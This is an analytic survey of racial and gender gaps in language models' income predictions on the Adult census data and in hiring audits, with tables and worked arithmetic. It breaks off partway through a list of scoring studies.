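Adult has been freely available online for decades, and language models learn from text collected online. If a model has seen the test data during training, which researchers call contamination, it may be recalling answers instead of predicting them. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) devised several checks for this in *Elephants Never Forget*. In one, they gave the model the first rows of a data file and asked it to continue word for word. In another, they started from a random place in the file.

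GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could continue Adult's opening rows but not random ones, probably because programmers often publish worked examples that show a dataset's first few lines. Four of five open models, including Llama 3.1 405B, also reproduced the opening rows. GPT-4 had memorised other old datasets more fully and could recite all of Iris, a famous table of flower measurements. Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 showed any sign of having memorised ACSIncome, which the researchers built from 2022 survey answers.

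These checks can prove memorisation but can't rule it out, because a model may have memorised rows that no prompt brings out. Besides Adult's first lines, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had learned the names of its columns, the values in them, and something about how those values were distributed.

Bordt and colleagues tested how much familiarity with a dataset helps by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same prediction tasks in several formats, each time with 20 solved examples. Renaming Adult's columns, recoding its values and rounding its numbers, without changing their meaning, lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 81% to 79% and GPT-3.5's from 78% to 75%. On ACSIncome, both models stayed at 77% or 78% in every format. Familiarity therefore seems to have added two or three percentage points on Adult, much less than on some datasets that the models had memorized.

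When the researchers replaced the column names with X1, X2 and so on, and the entries with numbers, accuracy on ACSIncome fell below 60%. Twenty examples were evidently too few for the models to learn the pattern from numbers alone. With the original words, the models could draw on what they had learned elsewhere about managers, cleaners, degrees and marriages. That knowledge makes a language model useful for predicting income, but it can also introduce stereotypes into the predictions.

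Liu and colleagues attribute the gap in GPT-3.5's answers to social biases in its training text rather than to patterns in the Adult data. These two sources are hard to separate if the training text was contaminated with parts of Adult. But recall poorly explains the size of the gap. A model that only repeated the patterns of 1994 should produce a gap close to the one in the records, as the trained classifiers do, and GPT-3.5's gap was more than twice as wide.

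Bordt and colleagues measured only accuracy, so it is unknown how much contamination changes the gaps between groups. A result from Adult is safer when it also appears on ACSIncome, but ACSIncome results still call for some caution because the finding of no contamination applies to the 2022 answers. Cruz and colleagues used the 2018 answers, which were public before the developers trained most of their models.

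### Do the gaps persist in newer models?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, tested four models from 2025 and early 2026 on the Adult dataset, along with the older GPT-4o mini. Newer releases have since overtaken those four. The language models in the table received no solved examples. The last row averages four ordinary classifiers: logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network. Each was trained on 80% of the records and tested on the rest. All gaps are in percentage points.

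| | Right answers | Group gap, sex | Equal-opportunity gap, sex | Group gap, race | Equal-opportunity gap, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 26 | 18 | 21 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 26 | 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 29 | 14 | 19 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 75% | 45 | 49 | 31 | 34 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 82% | 25 | 29 | 15 | 17 |
| Ordinary classifiers | 85% | 18 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

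Every language model has wider gaps than the ordinary classifiers on all four measures. The actual difference between men and women in the Adult dataset is a little under 20 points. The classifiers' gaps are just below that and all the language models' gaps are above it, so the language models must be making different errors for men and women. DeepSeek-v3.2's gaps are at least as wide as GPT-3.5's from 2023.

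The two studies suggest that the problem persists in newer and more capable models, but they do not establish a trend over time. Li and colleagues used a different prompt and different samples from the 2023 study, and they report only the size of each gap, not its direction.

In these results, a more accurate model is not always fairer. GPT-5 is more accurate than GPT-4o mini and has the same group gap by sex, but its equal-opportunity gap is much wider. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a slightly wider group gap than GPT-5 but less than half its equal-opportunity gap. Which of those two is fairer depends on whether it matters more to predict high income for equal shares of men and women or to identify actual high earners equally often in both groups.

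DeepSeek-v3.2's accuracy of 75% is no better than answering "no" for everyone, but the model did distinguish high earners from others. Its other scores imply that it found nearly 80% of high earners and wrongly labelled about a quarter of everyone else as high earners. A stricter cut-off would probably have improved its accuracy and would also have changed the gaps between groups.

### How a balanced test set shrinks the gap

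Some studies report much smaller gaps on the same data because they sample people differently. They pick equal numbers of men and women, or of Black and white people, and make half of each group high earners. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on a random sample and a balanced one, each with 512 people. The group gap by sex was 26 points in the random sample and 14 in the balanced one.

The arithmetic explains the drop. Balancing gives both groups the same base rate, so the real difference in income no longer contributes to the gap. If half of each group are high earners, then

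group gap = ½ × (difference in true positive rates + difference in false positive rates)

The gap that remains after balancing is due to unequal errors. For GPT-4o mini it was 14 points, and most of the other 12 came from the real difference between men's and women's incomes. The equal-opportunity gap is measured only among true high earners, so balancing should leave it roughly unchanged. The gap between men and women barely moved, from 16 points in the random sample to 15 in the balanced one. The gap by race fell from 26 to 20, but a random sample of 512 contains so few high earners from minority groups that a handful of people could account for the drop.

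A balanced test isolates the model's errors, while a random sample shows what would happen to a real population. Both are valid, but a gap found with one can't be compared with a gap found with the other. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, for example, uses a balanced set of 1,000 Black and white people from Adult. It tests three small models without post-training and finds that the results depend heavily on how the experimenter chooses the solved examples and words the prompt. It concludes that such tests reveal little about the model's own bias.

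### When a language model is the better choice

The ordinary classifiers have an advantage in these comparisons because they learn from tens of thousands of labelled cases, while the language models learn from none. Only organisations with good records can use that advantage, so the comparison may come out differently for those with few records.

In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) removed race and sex from the Adult records and had two Llama 3.1 models estimate each person's income and sex. They trained a small classifier on those estimates and another classifier directly on the table, both under the same fairness condition, and varied the number of labeled examples. With fewer than about 1,000 examples, the classifier trained on the estimates offered the better combination of accuracy and fairness. With more, the classifier trained on the table did better,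 because the estimates reduce each person to four numbers and extra examples can't restore the lost detail.

A language model can also learn from the full records through further training. After Li and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini this way, it predicted income correctly 87% of the time on Adult, slightly more often than the ordinary classifiers. Its group gap by sex fell to 17 points and its equal-opportunity gap to about 6. The training took around an hour and cost about eight dollars per task on average. The wide gaps in the earlier table therefore come from models that predict income from general knowledge alone, which is the cheapest and easiest way to use them.

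## Why is the income gap wider by sex than by race?

In the Adult records, the income gap between men and women is about twice the gap between white people and everyone else. Models that predict income from those records also show a larger gap by sex than by race. Language models widen both gaps by similar amounts, so most of the contrast between sex and race was already in the data. The contrast also depends on how researchers group people by race and what income they count as high.

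### How consistent the pattern is

In the tests by Li and colleagues, every model had a wider gap between the sexes than between racial groups. The sex gap was wider by about 8 points for the ordinary classifiers, 5 for GPT-4o mini and 10 to 14 for the four newer language models.

Error rates also mostly differ more by sex than by race. All five language models had a wider equal-opportunity gap by sex. The team also reports the average odds difference, which is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, so we can calculate the false positive gap. That gap is 14 points by sex and 9 by race for GPT-5, and about 16 for both for GPT-4o mini.

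In the team's balanced test, GPT-4o mini's group gap was instead wider by race (17.5 points) than by sex (14.3 points). After further training on the Adult records, the model's equal-opportunity gaps were nearly the same, at 5.5 points by sex and 5.9 by race, but its group gap was much wider by sex.

A separate test comes closer to measuring how models react to the attribute itself. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), a platform for testing language models, uses 810 short profiles based on the Adult dataset. The profiles combine two sexes, three races, three age bands, three levels of education, three lengths of working week and five types of work. That makes 810 possible combinations, so each evidently appears once. Women and men therefore have identical jobs, education and hours, and the profiles have no entry for marriage that could also indicate sex. The model classifies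 each person's income as below $50,000, between $50,000 and $70,000, or above $70,000.

The researchers measure how strongly the answers depend on each attribute with Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

Here χ² is the chi-square statistic for a table of answers by group, n is the number of answers, and k is the number of groups or of possible answers, whichever is smaller. V is 0 if the answers are unrelated to the attribute and 1 if the association is as strong as possible. The published score is 1 − V as a percentage, so a higher score means a weaker association.

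| | Sex | Race | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 87 | 94 | 45 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 94 | 95 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84 | 93 | 45 |
| Grok 3 | 81 | 95 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 86 | 65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 95 | 70 | 73 |

With 810 answers, chance alone would typically produce a V of about 0.05, or a score of 95, for either sex or race. The first four models are the large commercial ones. By an ordinary chi-square test, three of them have a sex score that differs clearly from chance, but none has a race score that does. The other 12 are open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and nine of them score worse for race than for sex.

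These scores weigh against the claim that language models in general react more to sex than to race, though they don't show which group benefits and cover only models from 2025 or earlier. Type of work matters far more than either in every row of the table except Llama 3.2 1B's.

### Base rates in the Adult records

Counting the people in the Adult dataset gives these base rates:

| | People | Earn above $50,000 |
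|---|---|---|
| Men | 32,650 | 30.4% |
| Women | 16,192 | 10.9% |
| White | 41,762 | 25.4% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,519 | 26.9% |
| Black | 4,685 | 12.1% |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 470 | 11.7% |
| Other | 406 | 12.3% |
| Everyone except white people | 7,080 | 15.3% |

The income gap is 19.5 points by sex and 10.1 points by race, with race coded as white or non-white, as is usual for the Adult dataset. The classifiers' gap by race, 9.8 points, is consistent with this coding.

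Subtracting these differences from the models' group gaps leaves the part that the models add:

| | Added to the gap by sex | Added to the gap by race |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifiers | −1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 25 | 20 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 6 | 5 |

Each language model adds about as much to the income gap by race as to the gap by sex, except GPT-4o mini, which adds more by race, and DeepSeek-v3.2, which adds more by sex. Relative to the recorded gaps, all five models exaggerate the gap by race more. GPT-4o mini's gap by race is about twice the recorded one, while its gap by sex is about a third wider than recorded. This greater exaggeration by race also explains the reversal in the balanced test, where base rates are equal and any gap comes from the model's unequal errors.

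The subtraction is rough because Li and colleagues dropped incomplete records, which changes the base rates slightly, and because a model that marks too many people as high earners tends to widen every gap. DeepSeek-v3.2 did this, so its large figures don't necessarily mean it is more sensitive to sex or race than the other models.

The table of base rates has another surprise. Black people in Adult are almost as unlikely as women to be high earners, at 12.1% against 10.9%. The gaps differ mainly because of who is on the other side of the comparison. For any two groups that together make up the whole dataset,

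gap = (overall rate − rate of the lower group) / (share of people in the higher group)

The overall high-income rate is 23.9%. Women are 13.0 points below it, and men make up 67% of the dataset, so the gap between women and men is 13.0 / 0.67, or about 19.5 points. Black people are 11.8 points below it, and everyone else makes up 90% of the dataset, so the gap between Black people and everyone else is 11.8 / 0.90, or about 13 points. Women and Black people are almost equally far below the overall rate, but the gap is much wider by sex because the rate for men includes no women, while the rate for white people includes thousands of low-paid women.

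### How the coding of race narrows the gap

Putting everyone who isn't white into one group narrows the racial gap further, because Asian people in the Adult dataset are slightly more likely than white people to have a high income, which raises the group's average. Comparing white people with Black people alone widens the gap from 10.1 points to 13.3. That 3.2-point increase is about a third of the difference between the race and sex gaps.

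The dataset also does not record Hispanic origin, which the US census treats as separate from race, and many Hispanic people in Adult appear as white. Since Hispanic workers earn less on average than other white workers, this lowers the rate for white people and probably narrows the racial gap a little more.

Coding race as two groups, white people and everyone else, can hide a bias. If a model scored Black people too low and Asian people too high, the two errors would partly cancel in the merged group. This coding could have hidden the differences between Black and Asian people that Cruz and colleagues found on ACSIncome.

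Finer racial categories make the estimates noisier. Li and colleagues tested on a fifth of the dataset, and that fifth contains roughly 200 high earners who aren't white. If a model classifies 70% of them correctly, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. Only about 11 of them would be American Indian, and at the same accuracy their margin would be 27 points.

GPT-4o mini's equal-opportunity gap by race was 16 points on the full test set but 26 on the random samples of 512 people, which each had about 11 high earners from the smaller racial group. The researchers report the size of each gap without its sign, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel when they average several runs, and noise tends to make gaps look wider for small groups. This affects estimates by sex less because women are a large group.

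### Moving the $50,000 line

Adult's $50,000 threshold for a high income isn't based on any theory of fairness, and researchers can't choose another because the dataset doesn't contain exact incomes. Ding and colleagues, who created ACSIncome, therefore also rebuilt Adult from the original survey with exact incomes included. When they changed the threshold, the size of the gap between groups changed, and so did the apparent success of methods for reducing it.

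To see why, suppose that men's median income is $30,000 and women's is $20,000, and that incomes in each group follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.7 for both.

| Line for a high income | Men above it | Women above it | Difference | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 94.2% | 83.9% | 10.3 points | 89% |
| $25,000 | 60.3% | 37.5% | 22.8 points | 62% |
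| $50,000 | 23.3% | 9.5% | 13.8 points | 41% |
| $100,000 | 4.3% | 1.1% | 3.2 points | 25% |

Every row uses the same incomes, and only the income cutoff changes. The difference between the groups is small at the lowest and highest cutoffs, where nearly everyone is on the same side, and largest when the cutoff is between the two medians. The ratio keeps falling as the cutoff rises, so the disparity gets steadily worse under the four-fifths rule, even though the difference grows and then shrinks.

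Where the line is drawn can also affect whether the gap is wider by sex or by race, because the two pairs of groups have differently shaped income distributions. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, women in full-time jobs in the early 2020s had median weekly earnings of about 83% of men's, and Black workers about 80% of white workers'. Asian workers earned roughly 30% more than white workers. By this measure, the gap between Black and white workers is at least as large as the gap between women and men.

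These figures aren't directly comparable with Adult because they describe the middle of the distribution instead of the top quarter, and they leave out part-time workers, who are more often women. But they suggest that the income gap in the United States isn't always wider by sex than by race, so not every model should be expected to reproduce that pattern.

The $50,000 threshold is closer to the middle of the income distribution in ACSIncome than in Adult, so gaps on the two datasets measure different things, even when the same model makes the predictions.

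### What gives away sex, and what gives away race

Adult has separate fields for marital status and relationship, the latter with values such as "husband", "wife", "own child" and "not in family". In all but a handful of records, husbands are male and wives are female. A model can therefore infer the sex of the 45% of people listed as husbands or wives, even if the sex field is missing.

The relationship entry is also closely tied to income. High earners make up 44.9% of husbands and 46.9% of wives, but only 8.3% of other men and 4.9% of other women. Women as a whole are much less likely than men to be high earners because 60.4% of the men in the dataset are husbands and only 14.4% of the women are wives.

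If the same share of women had been wives, with the rates unchanged, the share of high earners among women would have been

0.604 × 46.9% + 0.396 × 4.9% = 30.3%

The men's rate is 30.4%, so the gap would have disappeared.

This doesn't mean that marriage causes the gap, or that women would earn as much as men if more of them married. The Adult dataset contains more than eight husbands for every wife, while the numbers in the population are about equal. Wives without paid work can explain only part of this difference, so the dataset seems to leave out many married women who worked. Those women may have earned less than the ones it includes, in which case adding them would not have closed the gap. Still, marriage and sex are very hard to separate when testing a model on these records.

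Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2025) give a more general version of this result in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*. Using the rebuilt Adult records, they estimated each person's chance of a high income from 11 entries, including marital status, relationship, occupation and race, but not sex. The average estimated chance was still 18.0 percentage points higher for men than for women (95% confidence interval 17.0 to 19.1). When they converted the estimates into yes-or-no predictions, the equal-opportunity gap was 12 percentage points.

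They then asked how much sex adds once the other entries are known. Their measure is conditional mutual information:

I(Y; G | X) = E[log (p(G, Y | X) / (p(G | X) × p(Y | X)))]

Y is whether the person has a high income, G is the person's sex, and X is the other entries. The result is zero if sex and income are unrelated among people with the same other entries. Rudoler and colleagues estimated it at 0.0008. On the same scale, the uncertainty about whether a random person in Adult has a high income is about 0.55. Sex therefore adds almost no information about income beyond the other entries, although the estimate is distinguishable from zero.

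Apart from the race entry itself, no entry in Adult reveals race as clearly as "husband" reveals sex. Country of birth helps for some people, especially Asian immigrants, but most Black people in the United States were born there. Occupation and education carry some information, and so does marital status, because Black adults are less often married than white adults. The dataset doesn't contain names or neighbourhoods, which are strong proxies for race in other settings. A model that isn't given the race entry therefore has much less information about race than about sex.

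That should narrow the gap by race, but it cannot be the main reason Li and colleagues found a wider gap by sex than by race. The recorded difference is also smaller by race, and the ordinary classifiers' gaps closely match the recorded differences for both attributes.

### Taking the attribute out of the record

Deleting an entry is the simplest way to find out how much of a gap comes from the other information. Liu and colleagues removed sex from the Adult records, as described earlier, and race from the COMPAS records. The table gives GPT-3.5's gaps in points:

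| | With the attribute | Without it | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, group gap by sex | 39.9 | 28.7 | 72% |
| Adult, equal-opportunity gap by sex | 48.3 | 27.3 | 57% |
| COMPAS, group gap by race | 42.3 | 23.9 | 57% |
| COMPAS, equal-opportunity gap by race | 33.4 | 15.7 | 47% |

By both measures, more of the gap remained for sex than for race. This is consistent with sex having better proxies, but the comparison is weak because the datasets and tasks differ. The Adult prompt still contained marital status and relationship, while the COMPAS prompt still contained sex, age, charge severity, number of prior offences and the commercial risk rating. A proper comparison would remove sex and race in turn from the same income records, which this study could not do because its Adult prompts never included race.

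When entries overlap, the effect of removing one depends on which others have already been removed, so the first row can't be read as "72% proxies and 28% sex". For example, a crude model might predict a high income for anyone whose record contains "male" or "husband". On Adult, it would select all the men and practically none of the women, a gap of 100 points. Without the entry for sex, it would select only the husbands, and the gap would fall to 60. Without the relationship entry, it would still select all the men, and the gap would stay at 100. Removing the relationship entry therefore has no effect if it is removed first and an effect of 60 points if it is removed after the entry for sex, and neither figure is its true contribution.

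The test can't distinguish between two explanations for the part of the gap that remains after the deletion. A model that reads "husband" may treat the person as a married earner, or it may infer that he is a man and apply whatever it has learned about men. Deleting a line also changes the prompt for everyone, which can make a model more or less likely to answer yes and so change the gap for reasons unrelated to sex.

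Part of the remaining gap also reflects the actual difference in incomes, which was about 17 points in Liu and colleagues' sample. GPT-3.5's gap exceeded that difference by about 23 points with the entry for sex and by about 12 without it, so deleting the entry removed roughly half of the excess.

Together with the estimate by Rudoler and colleagues, this suggests that GPT-3.5 reacts to the word "female" or "male" itself. If sex adds almost nothing to the other entries as a guide to income, a model that uses the records well should hardly change its predictions when sex is removed. But GPT-3.5's group gap fell by 11 points and its equal-opportunity gap by 21. The two studies used somewhat different entries, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

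### Which attributes models choose when they write the rules

An organisation can ask a model to write a program that makes decisions, instead of asking it about each person. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 such programs for predicting income from the entries in Adult. Their prompt listed the available entries, with an instruction to select only the essential ones. They then changed one entry at a time and ran the programs again.

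In 93% of the programs, changing marital status altered the prediction for at least a tenth of the people. Changing sex did so in 78% of the programs, and changing race in none. The results for Google's Gemini were almost the same, at 93%, 84% and zero.

To rank the attributes, the researchers calculated the smallest change in each one that alters a prediction. For an unordered attribute with k possible values, the score is 1/k if some other value changes the prediction and 1 if none does. They averaged the scores over people and programs, with a lower average meaning a stronger influence. Marital status had the strongest influence at 0.569, followed by age at 0.707, sex at 0.835, region at 0.997 and race at 0.998.

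This measure depends on the number of values. Sex has two, so it could never score below 0.5, even if it decided every case. Marital status has seven in Adult and could go as low as 0.14. The ranking is therefore partly built into the formula, but it is possible to correct for this. If q is the share of predictions that some change of value can alter, then

average = 1 − q × (1 − 1/k)

Assuming that the researchers kept the dataset's original categories, the shares work out as follows:

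| | Possible values | Average | Predictions that can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 7 | 0.569 | 50% |
| Sex | 2 | 0.835 | 33% |
| Race | 5 | 0.998 | 0.3% |

The order stays the same, though the gap between marital status and sex is smaller than in the original numbers. Marital status still has some advantage because its six alternative values offer more chances to change a prediction than sex's one. Race has four alternatives, but changing it almost never changes a prediction, so it clearly ranks last.

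In another version of the prompt, GPT-4o had to name the information it would need to predict income before seeing the list of entries. The share of programs in which sex mattered fell from 78% to 36%, but the share in which marital status mattered fell only from 93% to 87%. GPT-4o seems to treat marital status as an ordinary predictor of income, as most experimenters do.

Attribute-swap tests like these miss the gap by sex that a program can produce from marital status alone. A rule that predicts a high income for every husband and wife in the Adult dataset, and for nobody else, would be right for 72% of people. It would predict a high income for 60% of the men and 14% of the women, a gap of 46 points, which is wider than GPT-3.5's. The rule would also favour white people over Black people without using race, because a larger share of them are married.

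## Do race and gender change hiring decisions?

The name on a job application usually has only a small effect on a language model's hiring decisions. In the largest audit, most gaps by race or gender are below two percentage points, and most models released since 2024 favor Black applicants and women. The gaps are far smaller than in income prediction, partly because hiring audits compare applicants who are identical except for the name, so real differences between groups can't contribute.

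### How a correspondence audit works

A correspondence audit is an attribute-swap test that labour economists developed to study human employers. They answer job advertisements with fictitious applications, using names that most people associate with one group or the other, and count the callbacks for each group. The method requires no data on who would have done the job well, because the qualifications are the same for both groups.

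Gao and colleagues take their human benchmarks from two such experiments. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study of employers in Boston and Chicago (2004), applicants with White names received 50% more callbacks than applicants with Black names (about 9.7% against 6.5%). Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. According to Gao's team, applicants with White names still had a higher callback rate, by 1.6 percentage points within the same employer and occupation.

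Their own audit keeps this design and replaces the employer with a language model:

1. Take a real job posting. The team used 6,006 entry-level US postings, sampled to match the companies in the 2022 experiment.
2. Write a profile with a school, grades and past jobs, and make an exact copy.
3. Put a distinctively Black name on one copy and a distinctively White name on the other.
4. Show the model the posting with one copy at a time. The prompt casts the model as a hiring manager and asks whether to call the candidate for a phone screen, with "yes" or "no" as the only permitted answers.
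5. Compare the two answers.

The team used four pairs per posting to test for race, a total of 24,024 pairs. To test for gender, they compared male and female names within each race, which doubled the number of pairs to 48,048. They always took the model's most probable answer and switched off written reasoning in the GPT-5 models.

Only pairs with different answers reveal anything about the gap. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White applicant gets a yes, c the number in which only the Black applicant does, and N the number of all pairs. Then

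gap = (b − c) / N

and McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain the difference between b and c:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For GPT-3.5, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap is 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, and χ² is about 186, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. Pairs that share a posting are not independent, so the team also resampled whole postings, and the conclusions did not change.

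Audits with more pairs can detect smaller gaps. If 5% of pairs get different answers, the margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points with 24,024 pairs but 2 points with 500. A small audit that finds no bias may have missed a gap of that size.

### Fourteen models on the same postings

In this table, a minus sign means the model favoured Black names or women. Brackets mark gaps that chance could easily explain. The share of yes answers comes from the race test.

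| | Released | Answers "yes" | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | May 2023 | 91% | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 52% | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
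| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | (−0.14) | (0.11) |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 is the only model that clearly favours White names and the only one that clearly favours men. Nine of the 13 later models favour Black names, and ten of the 12 with gender results favour women. Three of the smallest gaps (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok on race, Gemma on gender) are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-5.4-mini shows no clear race or gender gap.

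Neither attribute consistently matters more. Excluding GPT-5.4-mini, the race gap is larger in seven models and the gender gap in five. The later models with both results favour Black names by 0.8 points and women by 1.1 points on average, but without Claude 3 Haiku the averages are 0.9 points for Black names and 0.7 for women. On the Adult census records, by contrast, every model that Li and colleagues tested had a wider group gap by sex than by race, mainly because the recorded incomes differ more by sex.

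Gao and colleagues also report that models that favour Black names tend to favour women, and suggest that post-training causes both. The table gives little support for this. Across the 13 models with both results, the correlation is about 0.3, and without GPT-3.5 it is slightly below zero. Llama 3.1 8B has the widest race gap among the later models but a modest gender gap. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the widest gender gap and no clear race gap.

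There are other reasons for caution. GPT-oss-120b answered yes for 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the postings and the prompt were the same, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Many of the models are also small or cheap versions, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

### Did the direction really reverse?

The claim that hiring bias reversed between model generations is based on comparing one model from 2023 with 13 later ones. Two other teams audited GPT-3.5, and both found that it favoured women.

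In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that language models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. The racial differences were smaller in the two Mistral models. The researchers used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of a video interview. They changed names, titles and pronouns to make eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. They also replaced the applicant's college with one of three comparable Texas universities, because some colleges are associated with a particular race or gender. Eight models summarised each candidate and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

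In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 scored about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. Education, experience and skills were random, so with so many résumés, the race and gender groups should have been equally qualified on average.

| Audit of GPT-3.5 | Applications | Form of the answer | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
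| Gao and colleagues | Invented profiles, real postings | Yes or no | White names ahead | Men ahead |
| An and colleagues | Invented résumés | Score from 0 to 100 | Black men behind White men, Black women ahead of White women | Women ahead |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real applications from teachers | Rating from 1 to 5 after a summary | Minority names ahead | Women ahead |

The form of the answer may partly explain why the audits conflict. GPT-3.5 answered yes for 91% of the applicants in Gao's audit, so the names could change the outcome only for people close to rejection. The other two audits measured differences along the whole scale. In Gaebler's original applications, before any names were changed, Black and Hispanic applicants received GPT-3.5's top rating more often than White applicants but received at least a 4 less often. These estimates are imprecise, and real applicants may differ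 in quality, but they show how the same ratings can produce opposite racial gaps at different cut-offs.

The studies also differ in the type of job and the kind of application, and they may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, since OpenAI released several. Gaebler's team ruled out some explanations. GPT-3.5 still favoured women and minorities when the team gave it only résumés, reworded the prompt, or replaced the diverse Texan district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

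The claim that recent models seldom favour White or male names in this kind of test is therefore safer than the claim that earlier models generally did. In the published version of *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suspect that post-training produces the preference for women and minorities.

### When race and gender combine

A separate average for race and for gender can hide what happens to Black men. These are the score differences that An and colleagues found in GPT-3.5, in points out of 100, compared with White men:

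| | Men | Women | Difference between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Black | −0.30 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Difference between Black and White | −0.30 | 0.16 | |

A Black name lowers a man's score by 0.30 points and raises a woman's by 0.16. These effects partly cancel, so averaged over men and women, Black applicants score only 0.07 points lower than White applicants. If an employer accepts everyone with a score of at least 80, about 35% of applicants get through. Compared with White men, the chance of acceptance is 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 points higher for White women and 1.4 points lower for Black men.

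The team later added four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the team's own summary, reports that all five models favour women and that most score Black men below White men. It estimates that these biases could affect 150,000 Black men and about a million women in the US labour force. The estimate is extrapolated from GPT-3.5 and a cut-off that real employers may not use, so it is better read as an illustration than a forecast.

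Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, also found that Black men fared especially badly. As *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) describes, they treated screening as a search problem, using models to retrieve the résumés that best matched a job description rather than to make yes-or-no decisions. Such systems compare numerical representations of texts and may never go through the post-training that chatbots do.

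Newer chatbots can show a different pattern. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 recent models rate candidates for an operations manager job, with race and gender stated in the prompt rather than implied by a name. On average, the models rated Black applicants 1.14 points out of 100 higher than White ones and women 0.37 points higher than men. All 18 models favored Black applicants, and 17 favored women. A university degree added 2.13 points, more than race or gender did, although every candidate had the same experience and met every essential requirement. White men without a degree had the lowest average rating, 3.66 points below Black women with one.

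These differences might never affect a decision. The average rating was 94.7, and one rating in seven was exactly 100, so candidates this strong would pass almost any cut-off. The differences would matter if an employer ranked the candidates and interviewed only the top few.

Gao's team had the data to compare all four combinations of race and gender but reported results for each attribute separately. Their near-zero race gaps could therefore be averages of a penalty for Black men and an offsetting bonus for Black women.

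### Scoring, choosing and setting pay

Gender makes a much bigger difference when a model has to choose between two people. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each model saw every pair twice, with the names swapped the second time, so that neither gender had the better CVs. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of cases. Every model chose women more often than men, and women were chosen more often in all 70 professions, although the difference for carpenters could be due to chance.

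When the same models rated the same CVs one at a time, women's advantage was negligible, and no single model showed a significant difference. When a model must choose between two nearly equal candidates, even a tiny preference can decide the outcome, whereas on a scale from 1 to 10 it usually gives both the same rating. The 13.8-point difference between women and men would arise if the models chose the woman because of her name in about one pair in seven and split the rest evenly. It isn't comparable with a gap of one or two points in yes-or-no answers.

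The order of the CVs mattered even more than gender, since the models picked the first one 63.5% of the time. Rozado's design cancels out this effect, but it would remain if an employer showed the models each pair only once. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) note in *Can AI Judge You?* that Vohra and Ravikiran's preregistered 2026 audit also found that ties and order preferences were comparable to the demographic effects.

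A second experiment, reported in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), compared gender with ethnicity in the same format. It covered 12 desirable types of selection, such as promotion, and 12 undesirable ones, such as layoffs. For the desirable selections, 20 models chose women 56.4% of the time. Differences by ethnicity were tiny and disappeared when only names signalled ethnicity. For the undesirable selections, the models chose men 51.3% of the time, close to even. This result fits neither a general tendency to protect women, which should have led the models to choose men more often, nor a habit of picking women's names, which should have led them to choose women more often than men.

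Studies that score candidates one at a time mostly agree on women's advantage but not on race:

- *JobFair* (2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry.
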